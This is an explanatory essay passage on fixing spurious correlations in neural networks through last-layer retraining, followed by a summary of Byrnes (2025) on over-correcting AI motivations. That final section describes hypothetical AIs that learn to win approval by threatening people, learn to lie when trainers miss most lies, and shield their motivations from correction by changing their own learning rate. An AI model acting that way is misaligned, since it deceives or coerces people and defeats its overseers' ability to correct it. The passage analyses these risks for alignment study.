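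Such a nearly perfect result is to be expected, since a policy can't be misled by a feature that has no influence on it. As with the robots' reward models, the difficulty is knowing which features to exclude. The designers of a task built to contain a spurious feature know which one it is. Outside such tasks, the network may find a substitute for the excluded feature, as the drone's network did. The excluded feature may also matter at other times, as the car ahead does everywhere except at a red light. Tie training and the penalty for needless tool calls don't require anyone to name the feature, but someone still has to judge what counts as a tie and which calls are needless.

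### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features from earlier layers into a final score. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that networks which rely on backgrounds have often also learned to recognise the object. If so, the fault lies mainly in how the last layer weights object and background features. They retrained only that layer, using a small set of examples in which the background no longer predicted the answer. On standard tests, this matched or beat far more complicated methods.

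Suppose the score for "water bird" is 0.3 × bird + 0.7 × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A land bird over water scores −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, so the network classifies it as a water bird. If retraining changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the network correctly classifies it as a land bird. The earlier layers detect the background exactly as before.

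LaBonte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that last-layer retraining could work well even when the retraining set contained only a small proportion of the difficult examples. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it could improve accuracy on the worst-affected groups, but that the networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Later layers of image networks have been found to lose information about the real cue, which may be one reason, since the last layer can't give weight to a feature that no longer reaches it.

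Last-layer retraining resembles extinction in that the network still represents the spurious feature, but the feature has less influence on the output. The network may therefore relearn the association easily. If developers later train it on photographs in which backgrounds again predict the bird, only a few weights have to change, much as an animal can quickly relearn an extinguished fear.

Retraining differs from extinction in other respects. An animal still has the old association after extinction and can express it again in the right circumstances. Retraining overwrites the network's old weights, and the network has no separate memory of them, so they are lost unless someone saved a copy. If its parameters stay fixed, the network will give the same output for the same photograph a month later. It might still misclassify a new kind of photograph, such as one with an unusually vivid background,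 but only because the remaining weight of 0.1 is acting on a larger input.

### When correction goes too far

All these remedies assume that correction improves the learner. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that this assumption can fail when the outcome driving the correction is itself a flawed measure of what people want. The longer the value function of his hypothetical brain-like AGI keeps learning, the more closely the AGI's motivations match the reward function, including its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, such an AI might eventually learn that it can get approval by threatening people.

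Correcting an association could do harm when trainers mean to punish all lies but punish only the ones they discover. Suppose a lie brings an AI an average reward of 0.2 before any penalty, trainers discover one lie in ten, and each discovery brings a penalty of 1. The true average reward for lying is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. An AI that has attributed its early punishments to lying in general, and gives lying a value of −0.5, is wrong about its reward function but behaves as its trainers hoped. If it tells a few lies that nobody discovers, prediction errors will raise the value towards +0.1, and the AI will learn to lie as its reward predictions become more accurate.

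The same avoidance that keeps a child afraid of clouds can help keep an AI honest, because an AI that never lies never learns that lying can be rewarding. Byrnes compares this to how he refuses to try cigarettes so that he won't start to crave them. A capable AI might protect its motivations in the same way, or by changing its own learning rate. That would help if its motivations were good, but it would also let bad ones survive attempts to correct them.

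Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates to an AI's motivations after a fixed time is too crude, and that the usual remedies for overfitting don't address the problem. Those remedies help when a learner has learned coincidences in a limited sample. An AI that exploits a flaw in its reward function has learned the function correctly, and more data from the same function will confirm what it has learned.

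Byrnes thinks it is more promising to stop updates selectively, and suggests that human compassion works this way. In his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when another person is physically present, and when nobody is there, the brain stops adjusting what it has learned. People can therefore feel compassion for someone far away without gradually learning that distant suffering does not affect them. Byrnes offers this hypothesis about the brain as an illustration rather than a design.

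Stopping early is also risky, because the AI's motivations would depend on whatever it happened to learn first and might not extend sensibly to ideas it acquired later. Byrnes says he has no solution to this dilemma. His argument concerns systems that don't yet exist, and he gives no way to tell how much correction is too much. In the lying example, better detection would help more than changing the timing of the updates. If trainers discovered three lies in ten, the average reward for lying would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and further learning would no longer encourage lying.
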